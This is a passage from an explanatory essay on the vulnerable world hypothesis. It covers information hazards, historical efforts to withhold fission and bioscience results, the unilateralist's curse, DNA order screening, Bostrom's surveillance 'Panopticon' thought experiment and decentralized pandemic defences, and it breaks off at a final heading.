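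A failed search for dangerous technologies is good evidence of safety only if it would probably have found them had they existed. Suppose someone starts with even odds that an easy route to devastation exists. If a search had an 80 per cent chance of finding such a route and found nothing, the probability should drop to about 17 per cent. If the search had only a 10 per cent chance, it should drop to about 47 per cent. Before they understood combustion, chemists on the magnesium planet would also have had a low chance of finding the danger, probably without knowing it.

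Ćirković wants to make such searches more thorough. He objects that drawing balls from an urn is a poor model of invention, because technologies build on one another in ways that experts can trace. He proposes a map of possible technologies, like the "tech tree" in a strategy game, that would show where the dangerous ones lie. Biologists did something like this on a small scale when they warned about mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules. But a map would be least reliable far from existing knowledge, and a good one would also help attackers. Nielsen admits that, as a scientist, he is very tempted to try to prove that an easy method exists, but he thinks scientists should resist.

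Researchers could gather less dangerous evidence by measuring how long a competent laboratory takes to reproduce another's harmless but difficult work from written instructions alone, and whether that time is falling. Ouagrham-Gormley's case would be much weaker if newcomers could soon do routinely what used to take years of working beside an expert, while the sceptics' case would be stronger if newcomers kept failing despite better tools. Experiments on how much AI helps novices are also relevant here. A steady rise in the number of people lone attackers kill per dollar spent would answer Hanson's argument.

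Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* attributes part of the disagreement among experts to the fact that no biological attack on the feared scale has ever happened. A confidential review could settle the matter with far less harm than waiting for such an attack, if specialists with no stake in the answer examined the most worrying claims and published only their verdict. If several such panels independently judged a specific route workable, an outsider would have good reason to believe them without seeing the details. If the panels kept finding that the alleged routes failed at some practical step, outsiders should worry less about those routes, though they would have learned little about routes nobody had yet imagined.

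## Whether dangerous knowledge can be withheld

Even a panel that published only its verdicts would tell attackers which routes were worth exploring. This is an information hazard, which *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines as a risk that true information will spread and cause harm or help someone cause it.

Such hazards take several forms. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as a blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, which may be all a well-prepared person needs. The idea of a fission bomb was one, and other countries learned in August 1945 that such a bomb worked and was therefore worth the effort to build. An attention hazard comes from pointing to something already public. For example, a list of what defenders fear most saves an attacker much of the work of searching through countless ways of doing harm.

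In a 1999 memo, Osama bin Laden's deputy Ayman al-Zawahiri wrote that al-Qaeda had learned of biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easily they could be made. Al-Qaeda tried to make them, with little success. Nielsen suspects that early warnings about AI similarly inspired several power-hungry people to found what are now leading AI companies.

An editor can cut the instructions from a paper and print only the conclusion. This removes the data hazard (the risk from publishing specific details) but leaves the idea hazard (the risk from spreading the general idea). If attackers mainly lack practical skill, the conclusion alone doesn't help them much.

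Clumsy suppression can also backfire. *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by a former British intelligence officer, became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. Bostrom points out that an enemy who notices somebody hiding an idea may conclude that the idea is valuable.

### Szilard's campaign

In the easy-nukes story, Szilard must either explain the danger, which spreads the knowledge behind it, or stay silent and persuade hardly anyone. The real Szilard faced a milder version of this dilemma, which the historian Spencer Weart describes in *Scientists with a secret* (1976).

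In 1935 Szilard proposed that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. He predicted that many people would think action premature until it was too late. Leading British physicists were unimpressed because they thought his chain reaction would not work, and they were right about the mechanisms he was then considering. He had also patented his ideas to gain some control over their use, which made colleagues suspect that he wanted money.

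News of uranium fission reached New York in January 1939. Szilard urged secrecy on Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, who replied "Nuts!" Szilard later recalled that both men wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions.

On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a rival team in Paris. He explained that fission might release neutrons, which might make extremely dangerous bombs possible. He added that he might later send a cable asking Joliot not to publish. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot about his own fission work and didn't mention secrecy. When no cable came, Joliot's team assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea, and they published their discovery that fission does release neutrons.

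The Columbia physicists had found the same thing. On 15 March, as they finished their papers, German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. Fermi believed that publication was basic to scientific morality, but he went along with the majority and asked the journal *Physical Review* to hold the papers. When the French article appeared, Fermi thought there was no longer a secret to keep. Szilard answered that nobody had yet published the average number of neutrons per fission, which helps determine whether a chain reaction can sustain itself.

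Szilard and his friends then proposed that physicists send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had made a discovery first, but that the journals delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. Prominent British physicists promised support, and the editor of *Physical Review* joined in. Niels Bohr went along despite doubting that anyone could keep important results from military experts.

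Joliot refused, according to Weart, because he believed in the international fellowship of scientists and expected others to publish if he did not, which would have made it harder to raise money for nuclear power. The French also found it hard to take seriously a plan that seemed to come from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. The American government's official history of the bomb, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, instead attributes the refusal to an American letter that had gone to *Physical Review* before everyone had joined the agreement. Physicists went on publishing fairly freely for about another year.

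A second attempt worked, beginning in April 1940, when the physicist Gregory Breit proposed a committee to control publication in American journals. Editors sent Breit papers they were unsure about, and he usually consulted his colleagues and reported their decision. The Smyth Report calls the arrangement "very successful in preventing publication", although it was voluntary. By then Europe was at war, and the committee needed cooperation only from American journals. Most American physicists were soon doing war work anyway and had few papers to submit. They could also hope to receive credit later for research they withheld. APS News (2024) describes letters from the 1940s in which three leading physicists debated when to release it.

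One withheld result was that carbon could serve as a reactor's moderator, the material that slows down neutrons. In Germany, Walther Bothe measured graphite, a form of carbon, and wrongly concluded that it was unsuitable, which ended German experiments with it. If the Americans had published their result, the Germans might have noticed the mistake. The German programme had other problems too, so it is hard to say how much this mistake set it back.

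Secrecy about fission research was also evidence of a weapons project. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing on fission. He guessed the reason and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb programme.

### Why one publisher is enough

Joliot could block the 1939 agreement alone because a secret needs everyone's cooperation and publication needs only one person's. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that this leads to too much publication even if everyone means well. Suppose that publishing some result would do more harm than good, and that *N* people could each publish it. If each independently has a probability *p* of wrongly judging that publication would be good, the probability that at least one of them publishes is

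1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

With ten people and a 10 per cent chance of error each, the chance that at least one errs is about 65 per cent. With 20 people it is 88 per cent. The risk grows with the size of the group because the decision falls to whoever is most optimistic about publishing. The paper compares this to an auction, where the winner tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the object's value.

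The formula assumes that people make mistakes independently. Scientists in one field have similar training and read the same papers, so they often make the same mistakes. If all ten were always right or wrong together, the chance of publication would be only 10 per cent. The real figure is probably between 10 and 65 per cent.

In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realized that fission might lead to a bomb, and at first he resolved to tell nobody. When war broke out he decided that the Germans were probably working on one and confided in colleagues, which by Bostrom and colleagues' account set off Britain's bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat and left the Manhattan Project. Others may have had the same idea and kept quiet, but their silence could not keep it secret once he had shared it.

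The paper proposes a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should become less willing to act alone. They could pool their information, but if they disagree about whether to reveal a secret, pooling may spread it. They could each demand stronger evidence before acting. In the example, each of the ten would have to cut their chance of error to about 1 per cent to bring the group's back down to 10 per cent. Or they could defer to a law, an institution or a vote. If the ten voted and published only with a majority of at least six, the chance of a wrong decision would be about one in 7,000, again assuming independent errors.

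The obvious objection is that dissenters have often been right. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, though most people with access to them would presumably have voted against leaking them. Bostrom and colleagues concede that universal conformity may not have improved history. But they answer that people may remember successful mavericks better than harmful ones, and that earlier societies suppressed new ideas so heavily that some defiance was a useful corrective. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a reply to their paper, emphasizes their concession.

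Neither side has counted the cases. But even if past acts of defiance have done good on average, none of them could have killed a billion people. Someone who wrongly withholds a result can usually publish it later, but nobody can withdraw a method once thousands of people have copied it.

### Three decisions about disclosure

In 1979 *The Progressive*, an American political magazine, prepared an article by Howard Morland on how the hydrogen bomb works. Morland had worked out the mechanism without access to classified documents, but American law treats all information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment somebody thinks of it, unless the government has declassified it. The magazine's staff believed that secrecy let a small elite run nuclear policy without proper public scrutiny. Morland, quoted by Bostrom, wrote that giving a few "designated ‘experts’" the power to put topics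 off limits helped the nuclear establishment carry on as usual.

The government sued, and in March a federal judge stopped publication. He reasoned that wrongly ruling against the magazine would infringe press freedom, but wrongly ruling against the government could open the way to nuclear annihilation. In September a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter containing much of the same information. The government dropped its case, and the magazine published the article in November.

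The lawsuit delayed the article by about six months and made it famous. Readers also learned from the lawsuit that the government considered the contents dangerous, which an obscure magazine could not have established. Nobody has publicly shown that the article helped a country build a hydrogen bomb. That is weak evidence that publishing such information is safe, because a hydrogen bomb needs a fission bomb to set it off, so nobody without fissile material could have used the article to build one.

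The second dispute began in 2011, when two research teams submitted papers on how they had made a bird flu virus able to spread between mammals. They wanted to know whether such a virus could arise naturally and start a pandemic. In December, a US government advisory board recommended that the journals *Nature* and *Science* publish the conclusions but leave out the details needed to repeat the work. The next month, 39 influenza researchers announced a 60-day pause in such experiments, but it lasted about a year.

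The plan to cut the details was hard to carry out because health officials and vaccine researchers in many countries had good reason to see the full results, and nobody had a workable way to share them with only the right people. A meeting of experts at the World Health Organization favoured full publication after a delay. In March 2012 the American board reversed itself after seeing revised manuscripts, unanimously for one paper and by 12 votes to 6 for the other. Both papers appeared in full within three months.

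Bostrom thinks the attempt at restraint may have been worse than useless, because the dispute drew more attention to the results than quiet publication would have. No publicly known attack has used them, but few people were able to repeat the work, so the absence of an attack would be unsurprising even if the board had chosen badly. The dispute also shifted attention from publication to the earlier decision about which experiments to do. In 2014 the American government paused funding for some research of this kind, and three years later it lifted the pause and introduced a new system of review.

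In December 2024, before anyone could make mirror bacteria, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that such organisms might escape much of the immune defence of people, animals and plants and spread widely. The molecules of living cells have a particular handedness, like a left or right glove, and those of mirror organisms would have the opposite one. Some of the scientists had previously worked towards making mirror cells. The group recommended that nobody try to create mirror organisms, and that funders not fund attempts, unless strong evidence emerged that the organisms would be safe. It did not want to stop research on individual mirror-image molecules, which may be useful as medicines.

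Researchers discussed the proposal at several international meetings in 2025, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. Scientists still disagreed about how close harmless research should be allowed to come to creating a living mirror cell. In January 2026 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which sets the Doomsday Clock, complained that the international community had no plan for the risk. The restraint therefore depends mostly on the choices of scientists and funders. It has also hardly been tested, since the scientists who issued the warning thought a mirror organism was at least ten years away.

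This warning largely avoided Szilard's dilemma. The scientists announced the danger before the method existed, accepting an idea hazard to prevent a data hazard. Few readers could have used the idea, because making a mirror organism would take much skilled work, but a handful of funders and laboratories could act on the warning at once. A similar announcement about a weapon as easy to make as the glass-and-battery bomb would have been a disaster.

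### When publication helps defenders

Publishing details of a danger informs both attackers and defenders, so the effect depends on which side can do more with them. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) work out the conditions under which each side gains more, mainly for AI researchers deciding what to publish.

Publication does little to help attackers who would have acquired the knowledge anyway or who can't use it. It most helps those in what the paper calls a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply a discovery but not to make it themselves. Who falls in this zone depends on what is published, since a scientific insight mainly helps experts, while a ready-made tool also helps beginners.

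Publication helps defenders if they did not already know about the danger, if it brings more people to work on the problem, and if a good defence exists that they can put in place cheaply and quickly.

Software flaws often meet these conditions. A programmer can usually write a fix within weeks, the fix removes the flaw completely, and the software company can send it to millions of computers over the internet. Attackers may also find the flaw independently, so keeping it secret protects users less than it seems to. Researchers who find a flaw therefore usually warn the company first and publish later.

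Defences against pathogens are often hard to find and slow to deploy. Researchers have sought an HIV vaccine for decades without success, and some viruses may have no good defence. Even the COVID-19 vaccines, which scientists developed exceptionally fast, took about eleven months to reach the public after the virus's genetic sequence appeared, and vaccinating billions of people takes longer still. Shevlane and Dafoe accept that publication may still be right where scientists could develop an effective treatment in reasonable time.

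The difference lies in how easily people can apply the remedy, and it matters outside computing too. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. Locksmiths called him irresponsible. Publishing a weakness was normal in his field, but owners could fully remove this one only by replacing each building's whole system of locks.

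Nuclear weapons are an extreme case of publication helping attackers more than defenders. If scientists had published uranium enrichment methods in the 1960s, India and Pakistan would have become better able to destroy each other's cities but hardly better able to protect their own, because a centrifuge design does not help anyone build a bunker. Publishing the easy-nukes method would likewise help attackers and hardly help defenders.

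Researchers often defend publication by saying that another group will publish soon anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should set this argument aside and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. If ten teams each publish because they expect the other nine to, they make their own prediction come true. The argument is stronger when someone outside the field's control is certain to release the result, since withholding it then has drawbacks and protects nobody.

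The framework covers only deliberate misuse and protection against it. It leaves out other benefits of publication, such as economic growth and public oversight of science, so a paper that helps attackers slightly more than defenders might still be worth publishing.

### Openness and its costs

Scientists depend on open criticism to find mistakes. Bothe's error about graphite survived partly because nobody outside Germany published a better measurement. That helped the Allies, but in peacetime the same kind of secrecy would make errors about vaccines and reactor safety harder to correct. It would also make it harder to correct mistaken claims of danger, and Thorstad suspects that claims about the danger of engineered pandemics are mistaken.

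Openness also gets more people working on defences and limits what those in power can do. A government that justified drastic measures with secret evidence would be hard to hold to account. Bostrom observes that states designed their secrecy systems mostly to protect military and intelligence secrets or to spare insiders embarrassment, not to manage dangerous science. States have also sometimes judged science poorly. In the 1970s and 1980s, several American agencies tried to block the publication and use of strong encryption, which now protects online banking and shopping.

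The main argument for withholding dangerous knowledge is that nobody can undo publication. Nielsen long believed that basic science should stay open and fast, with limits only on plainly harmful uses. The vulnerable world hypothesis has made him doubt that this principle should hold forever, but he does not know what should replace it, or when. He also wants to keep most of the benefits of a liberal society.

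These positions conflict less than they seem to if secrecy covers very little. Leaving a few technical details out of a handful of papers a year would do little damage to criticism or freedom, provided that independent specialists could still check the missing parts. Banning a whole field would do great damage, as closing the physics departments does in the easy-nukes story. Keeping the list of secrets short is hard, because officials have a reason to keep adding to it. They can expect blame if they approve a disastrous paper, but hardly anyone notices the discoveries that never happened because they stopped one.

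### What delay is worth

Bostrom considers censorship "at best a stopgap measure", because information leaks and other people rediscover it. Most scientific communities have no experience judging the risks of publishing dangerous information and no way to enforce a decision. If one journal rejects a paper, its author can send it to another or post it online. Bostrom also admits the historical record may be biased, since the public would not know about a fully successful act of suppression.

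Secrecy can keep dangerous knowledge from the public for decades, as it did with the hydrogen bomb. American scientists worked out the design in 1951. Other governments rediscovered it fairly quickly, and the Soviet Union, Britain, China and France had all tested hydrogen bombs by 1968, but the public did not learn the mechanism until 1979. Each government that found the secret had strong reasons to keep it. A biological discovery would be much harder to keep secret if thousands of academic laboratories could make it and their researchers' careers depended on publishing.

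A simple model combines rediscovery with the unilateralist's curse. Suppose a new group independently makes the same dangerous discovery once a year on average, and each group has a 10 per cent chance of publishing it. If the groups that don't publish never reveal it, the secret lasts ten years on average. If half the groups publish, it lasts two years. If better tools also make the discovery ten times as frequent, it lasts about ten weeks. So norms among scientists can delay publication for a long time while few people are able to make a discovery, but for much less time once many can.

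Delaying publication of a dangerous method helps if defenders use the time. Suppose a method, once published, would carry a 1 per cent risk of devastation each month until a defence was ready, and the defence will be ready three years from now. Immediate publication would carry a total risk of about 30 per cent. A year's delay would reduce this to about 21 per cent, and even a month's delay would reduce it by 0.7 percentage points. At Bostrom's threshold of 1.2 billion deaths, the month's delay would save about eight million lives on average. Bostrom makes the same point without numbers in reply to scientists who say somebody else will make the discovery anyway. He adds that if their work really made no difference to the timing, it would be a waste of effort and they should stop for that reason.

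The calculation assumes that work on the defence continues during the delay. If nobody starts until the method is public, the delay postpones the danger and the defence equally, and the risk after publication is still 30 per cent. A software researcher can get work on the defence started before publication by privately warning the one company that has to fix the flaw. Defending against a pandemic involves health agencies, vaccine makers and laboratories in many countries, so warning them all would bring back Szilard's dilemma.

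Secrecy can also gain less time than expected. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, four years after the Americans, with help from spies in the Manhattan Project. Bostrom reports that without the spies, the Soviets would probably have succeeded within another year or two, so even perfect secrecy would have added little delay. If no adequate defence is possible, delay only postpones the danger, though many people would still prefer a catastrophe that came after their own lifetimes.

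## What could protect a world in which the knowledge is public

Even if millions of people know how to carry out a catastrophic act, governments can still keep most people from getting the means, reduce the number who want to do it, stop those who try, or make the act less destructive. Each response targets a different premise of the argument, but none works against every kind of act.

| Response | Premise it attacks | When it works | What defeats it |
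|---|---|---|---|
| Control the materials | Very many people can do it | The act needs something rare | An act that uses household goods |
| Limit who has the skill or equipment | Very many people can do it | Only specialists can do it | Tools that anyone can use, or a trusted insider |
| Change motives | Some would choose to | Devastation takes many willing people | An act that takes only one |
| Intercept attempts | Nothing reliably stops them | Preparation is slow and looks unusual | A quick act that looks like ordinary life |
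| Limit the damage | The act devastates civilization | Protection is cheap and spreads quickly | Harm that is instant, or that nobody can block |

### Keeping the means scarce

Control of materials has worked well for nuclear weapons, because the plants that produce fissile material are few and conspicuous, and ordinary people have no use for the material. Bostrom thinks the world would be better off if enriching uranium became even harder. He would discourage research into cheaper and more compact enrichment methods, because slightly cheaper nuclear power would not make up for the added risk.

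Controls are harder to design for materials with everyday uses. The European Union bars members of the public without a licence from buying concentrated forms of several chemicals that bombers have used, but lets businesses buy them. Such a restriction is tolerable for a few products with good substitutes but would be impossible for glass or metal.

If a dangerous act needs trained people or special equipment, governments can control access to those even when the knowledge is public. Bostrom suggests background checks in some biological laboratories, licences for amateur genetic engineers, closer tracking of key equipment and better protection for whistleblowers. Such checks can miss an insider. In 2001 somebody posted letters containing a pathogen to American politicians and journalists, and five people died. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at a government biodefence laboratory.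 He died before any trial, and an expert panel later found that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove he was the sender.

Even very good controls may not be enough. If eight billion people each had a one-in-a-billion chance per year of destroying the world, civilization's median survival time would be about a month. If controls took the means away from 99 per cent of them, it would still be under nine years.

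### Screening orders for DNA

Many biologists buy DNA from companies that make it to order. A company can compare each order with a database of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is and why they want the DNA. This screening is useful because a few suppliers serve many laboratories, and it inconveniences honest customers little. Bostrom would go further and have a small number of closely monitored companies provide DNA synthesis as a service, instead of letting anyone buy a synthesis machine.

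Large suppliers formed a consortium in 2009 and agreed to screen orders voluntarily. The consortium says its members have about 80 per cent of the world's capacity. Screening could still miss more than 20 per cent of dangerous orders, because customers can choose a supplier that doesn't screen. A legal duty on every supplier to screen would therefore add more protection than one would expect from covering the remaining 20 per cent of capacity.

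At the start of 2026, the United States, Britain and the European Union still had no general law requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders. In 2024 the American government drew up rules requiring federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screened. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the rules within 90 days, and the deadline passed without a new version. Britain published voluntary guidance in October 2024. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would make screening compulsory, but the European Parliament and the member states must agree on it before it becomes law.

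Screening can detect only known dangers, and it protects less as more laboratories acquire their own DNA synthesizers. It also can't prevent an attack that doesn't use made-to-order DNA. But it is cheap, and it can stop a person who has the knowledge and the motive without monitoring the rest of the population.

### Intercepting every attempt

If the means of destruction are widely available, threats of punishment won't stop people who accept their own deaths. Bostrom calls those who would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves the "apocalyptic residual", and he thinks that shrinking this group far enough would take something like re-engineering human nature worldwide. The remaining option is to catch people before they complete an attack.

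Bostrom illustrates how far this might go with an imaginary system called the High-tech Panopticon, after the philosopher Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could watch every inmate. Everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and software classifies the wearer's hand movements and nearby objects. If something looks suspicious, the software sends the feed to a monitoring station, where a "freedom officer" watches and listens. The officer can ask the wearer for an explanation or a better view, or send an inspector, a drone or the police. People may take the tag off only where other sensors monitor them, which includes most buildings and vehicles.

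To protect privacy, the system blurs intimate parts of the body and can hide faces and names until investigators need them. Software and human supervisors also watch for abuse by the officers.

Bostrom calculates that if monitoring one person came to cost about $140 a year, monitoring everyone would cost less than 1 per cent of world GDP. He thinks the system might even save money by nearly eliminating many ordinary crimes. The $140 is his assumption, not an estimate of the current cost. Monitoring eight billion people at that price would cost about $1.1 trillion a year. Even if the equipment were free, $140 would pay for only 14 hours of an officer's time at $10 an hour, so software would have to screen out more than 99.8 per cent of each person's year without human review.

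The system would also have to be extraordinarily reliable. Suppose one in a million people worldwide, Bostrom's figure, try to carry out the act every year. That is about 8,000 attempts, and if the police stop 99.9 per cent of them, eight succeed. If one success is enough to end civilization, it would last about six weeks on average. For civilization to have an even chance of lasting a century, the police could miss no more than about one attempt in 1.15 million.

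That calculation is somewhat too pessimistic, because people in prison can't try again. Suppose all 8,000 tried in the first year, and after that the only new attempts came from the roughly 130 people born each year who would grow up to try. There would be about 21,000 attempts in a century, and the police could miss no more than one in 30,000. That is still much stricter than 99.9 per cent, and the greatest danger would come in the first year, when the system had the least experience.

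The required standard is much lower if each successful attempt does less damage. If each of the eight yearly successes killed a million people, deaths would take 150 years to reach Bostrom's threshold of 1.2 billion. Stopping 99.9 per cent of attempts would then prevent civilizational devastation as he defines it, though eight million people would still die every year.

Catching nearly every plotter would also mean catching innocent people. Bostrom thinks that after a few great cities had been destroyed, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. With 8,000 plotters, that means 800,000 innocent prisoners. To stay within that limit, the system could wrongly accuse no more than one person in 10,000 worldwide. If it wrongly accused one in a hundred, 80 million innocent people would be locked up.

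Interception must also work in every country. If 1 per cent of humanity lived in states that refused to take part, about 80 of the 8,000 would be outside the system, ten times as many as it missed everywhere else. Bostrom thinks that if a single malicious act could kill billions, it would be unacceptable for even one state to refuse, including on the grounds that its constitution protected privacy. He therefore pairs surveillance with strong global governance.

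### The case against the Panopticon

Bostrom does not recommend building this system. He writes that his paper "offers no judgment about the overall balance" of arguments for and against more surveillance and global governance. He leaves out most of the drawbacks because he thinks readers already know them, and he warns against taking the omission as a sign that they are weak. He claims that the vulnerable world hypothesis provides one reason in favour, with a strength roughly proportional to the hypothesis's probability.

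But Bostrom also argues against waiting until a danger appears. A popular blogger might explain tomorrow how anybody could misuse a result that a laboratory published last week, leaving only hours or days to respond, while a surveillance system would take years to build. Governments could therefore build the system in advance and leave most of it switched off. Bostrom admits that this would be a system for "turnkey totalitarianism", which a later government could start using at once. To reduce that risk, he suggests that the system should need permission from several independent bodies to operate, and should show officials only the information they legitimately need.

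Sears (2020) argues in *Existential Security* that policy should aim at the survival of humanity, because policies designed for national security can make threats to everyone worse. This argument counts against a shortcut that Bostrom allows in theory, though not against the Panopticon itself. In the shortcut, one superpower becomes dominant enough to impose protection on everyone else. Other states would have reason to see that dominance as a threat, and their resistance could start the wars that global governance is supposed to prevent.

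In *Existential security*, a response to Sears, Hobson and Corry (2023) doubt that anyone can speak for humanity as a whole. They fear that a "global security elite" would act within the existing international hierarchy and present its own interests as everybody's. They also distinguish a threat, which is direct and looming, from a risk, which may be distant and uncertain. Emergency measures can end when the threat does, but there is no natural point at which to end measures against everything that might one day become a threat.

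Ćirković thinks Hobson and Corry misunderstand Bostrom. He argues that Bostrom's measures would increase the danger of totalitarianism only in proportion to the size of the threat. That defence works for a danger people can already see, but not for a system built in advance. Governments would have to decide how much surveillance was proportionate to a danger nobody had identified, and no evidence could show that the danger had passed. Hobson and Corry are right about this, though they do not say what they would do if an easy way to kill billions became public.

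*In Defense of Posthuman Vulnerability* (Liedo and Rueda, 2021) distinguishes the vulnerability that everyone shares from the extra vulnerability that comes from a person's circumstances. The paper is mainly about transhumanism, the project of enhancing human beings through technology, but the distinction also applies to the Panopticon. The Panopticon would make everyone less vulnerable to an attack, but it would make some people much more vulnerable to the authorities, especially dissidents and members of distrusted minorities, whose ordinary behaviour the software or the officers might flag as suspicious.

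Governments have often kept powers they took in an emergency. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, call the habit of using a crisis to reassert authority the "Stomp Reflex". The United States passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and American surveillance is still broadly based on its provisions. Fear of a sudden nuclear war led the country to let the president launch nuclear weapons alone. Cremer and Kemp also cite a study of natural disasters in which governments with more emergency powers saw more deaths, even after the researchers adjusted for severity. The powers may not have caused the additional deaths, because countries with broad emergency powers may also be worse governed in other ways.

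The worst outcome would be a permanent tyranny. Survivors of a collapse can rebuild, and people sometimes overthrow ordinary dictators, but a rebellion takes planning, which the Panopticon would detect. Bostrom calls a world government a single point of failure because a regime captured by a harmful ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative.

Whether that risk is worth taking depends mainly on how likely the catastrophe is. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a permanent tyranny has a 0.5 per cent chance of taking over the system each year, or about 39 per cent over a century. If everyone already knew an easy way to end the world, civilization would have almost no chance without the system, and many people would accept those odds. If there were only a 1 per cent chance that such a method would ever appear, building the system would exchange a small danger for a much larger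 one. This is why evidence that such a method exists matters so much before anyone builds the Panopticon.

### Surveillance that protects liberty

Nielsen finds Bostrom's proposal extreme and suspects that there are other solutions. He nevertheless asks whether people could design a surveillance system that made them freer, which he calls "provably beneficial surveillance". It would detect and suppress catastrophic risks while guaranteeing liberties at least as good as today's, including many kinds of privacy and the freedom to develop most science and technology. He uses "provably" to mean very strong guarantees, with mathematical proofs where possible and practical safeguards elsewhere.

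He is somewhat encouraged that Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi, the East German secret police, knew about most citizens, yet seems to have done much less harm. He also notes that the people who build surveillance systems usually work with little outside oversight, seldom divide the work among bodies with different motives, and often face no real competition. Since designers have hardly tried these protections, he thinks there may be easy improvements.

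The comparison with Apple is weaker than it looks, because Apple cannot imprison anybody and loses customers if it abuses their trust. A system able to stop mass murderers would need police powers, and nobody could switch to a competitor. Officials' good behaviour in quiet years would also be weak evidence of how they would act after an attack destroyed a city.

Outside oversight would also be difficult, because auditors can't judge whether a system is looking for the right things unless they know what it is looking for, and a full list would be an information hazard. That problem is smaller once a method is public, since the auditors would learn nothing that attackers did not already know. Nielsen has posed a research question rather than produced a design, but it is a better question than whether people should simply trust the authorities.

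### Developing defences first

Researchers can also try to develop defences before the dangers arrive. Bostrom's principle of differential technological development is to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, so that the protective ones arrive first. This can help even if people will eventually invent everything that is possible. If a method of attack becomes public in 2040, a defence that arrives in 2043 instead of 2039 leaves the world without that protection for three years.

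The principle requires people to tell in advance which technologies are dangerous. In Bostrom's original urn they can't, because the colour of every ball is a surprise. He therefore imagines balls whose texture gives some clue to their colour, with elastic bands between them so that pulling out one drags others along. He thinks it is fairly obvious, for instance, that researchers should improve the monitoring of disease outbreaks and should not work on biological weapons.

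Cremer and Kemp doubt that anybody can reliably sort technologies that don't exist yet. They also ask why adjusting the speed of many linked technologies should be easier than banning the dangerous ones. Their example of a ban is weather modification, which the United States used in the Vietnam War to lengthen the monsoon and disrupt enemy supplies. A 1976 treaty banned hostile uses, and research seems to have declined. But states were giving up a technique of uncertain military value, so the case is weak evidence that they would give up a powerful one.

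Bans and delays help most before a method is known. Once it is public, the useful half of the principle is speeding up defences, which somebody has to pay for. Nielsen points out that safety is largely a public good. A company that makes a city safer can't easily charge everyone who benefits, so markets supply too little safety. He suggests new financial instruments, or taxes on technologies that impose risks on other people.

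Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a related programme in a 2023 manifesto. He calls it d/acc, for defensive acceleration, and the "d" also stands for decentralization, democracy and differential development. He wants people to build technologies that make defence easier than attack, such as systems that clean indoor air and more secure software. He prefers defences that individuals and communities can run themselves, because a central authority strong enough to protect everyone could also oppress them.

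This avoids the Panopticon's main drawback. A filter in a school protects the pupils without recording what they do, and a government that later turned tyrannical could hardly misuse it. However, d/acc works only if there is a defence that ordinary people can install, and no household device would protect anyone from a nuclear bomb next door. Nielsen is also uneasy about how much power technological solutions of every kind give to the people who understand and build them.

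### Pandemic defences

An infectious disease is the case in which decentralized defence looks most promising, because each infection that people prevent also prevents the later infections it would have caused. Suppose each infected person would infect three others. If cleaner air prevents 30 per cent of infections, respirators 40 per cent of the rest and quicker isolation of the sick 25 per cent of what is left, each person infects

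3 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.75 ≈ 0.95

others, and the outbreak shrinks. None of the three measures would be enough alone. Unlike interception, this kind of defence can succeed even if it often fails in individual cases.

Early detection makes the other measures more effective. If cases double every four days, finding an outbreak 20 days sooner leaves about 1/32 as many cases to deal with. Laboratories may detect an outbreak before doctors do by testing sewage or samples from airline passengers for genetic material from pathogens. A European Union law that took effect in January 2025 requires member states to monitor sewage for threats to public health, but gives them until July 2027 to write it into national law.

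Respirators, ventilation, air filters and germicidal lamps can protect people before anyone has identified the pathogen or developed a vaccine. Governments have set a goal of developing a vaccine within 100 days, far faster than for COVID-19. If cases doubled every four days, one case would become 33 million in that time. If equipment like respirators and air filters lengthened the doubling time to 20 days, one case would become 32.

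These measures also reduce influenza and other ordinary diseases, so they would be useful even if no attack ever came. Adoption is still slow. In 2023 ASHRAE, an American engineering society, published a standard for controlling airborne infection in buildings, but owners don't have to follow it unless a building code requires it. Reusable respirators last much longer than disposable masks, but they protect nurses and power-station workers only if employers buy them before the emergency.

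Countries have strengthened some preparations for pandemics and weakened others. Members of the World Health Organization adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025, but countries could not sign it until they had settled a disputed annex on sharing pathogen samples and the resulting benefits. Stronger international health regulations took effect that September. The United States rejected them, and it left the organization in January 2026. In August 2025, its health department had begun winding down almost $500 million worth of projects, 22 in all, to develop mRNA vaccines, which scientists can adapt to a new virus more quickly than other types.

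Some of the technology for a much better defence exists, but few people have it where they live and work. Air filters and respirators would do little against a disease that did not spread through the air. Ćirković proposes a more drastic way to limit the damage, settling people in space so that no single catastrophe could reach everyone. He concedes that this is not a near-term prospect. It would also do more to protect the species than to protect the billions of people still on Earth.

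### When public knowledge is tolerable

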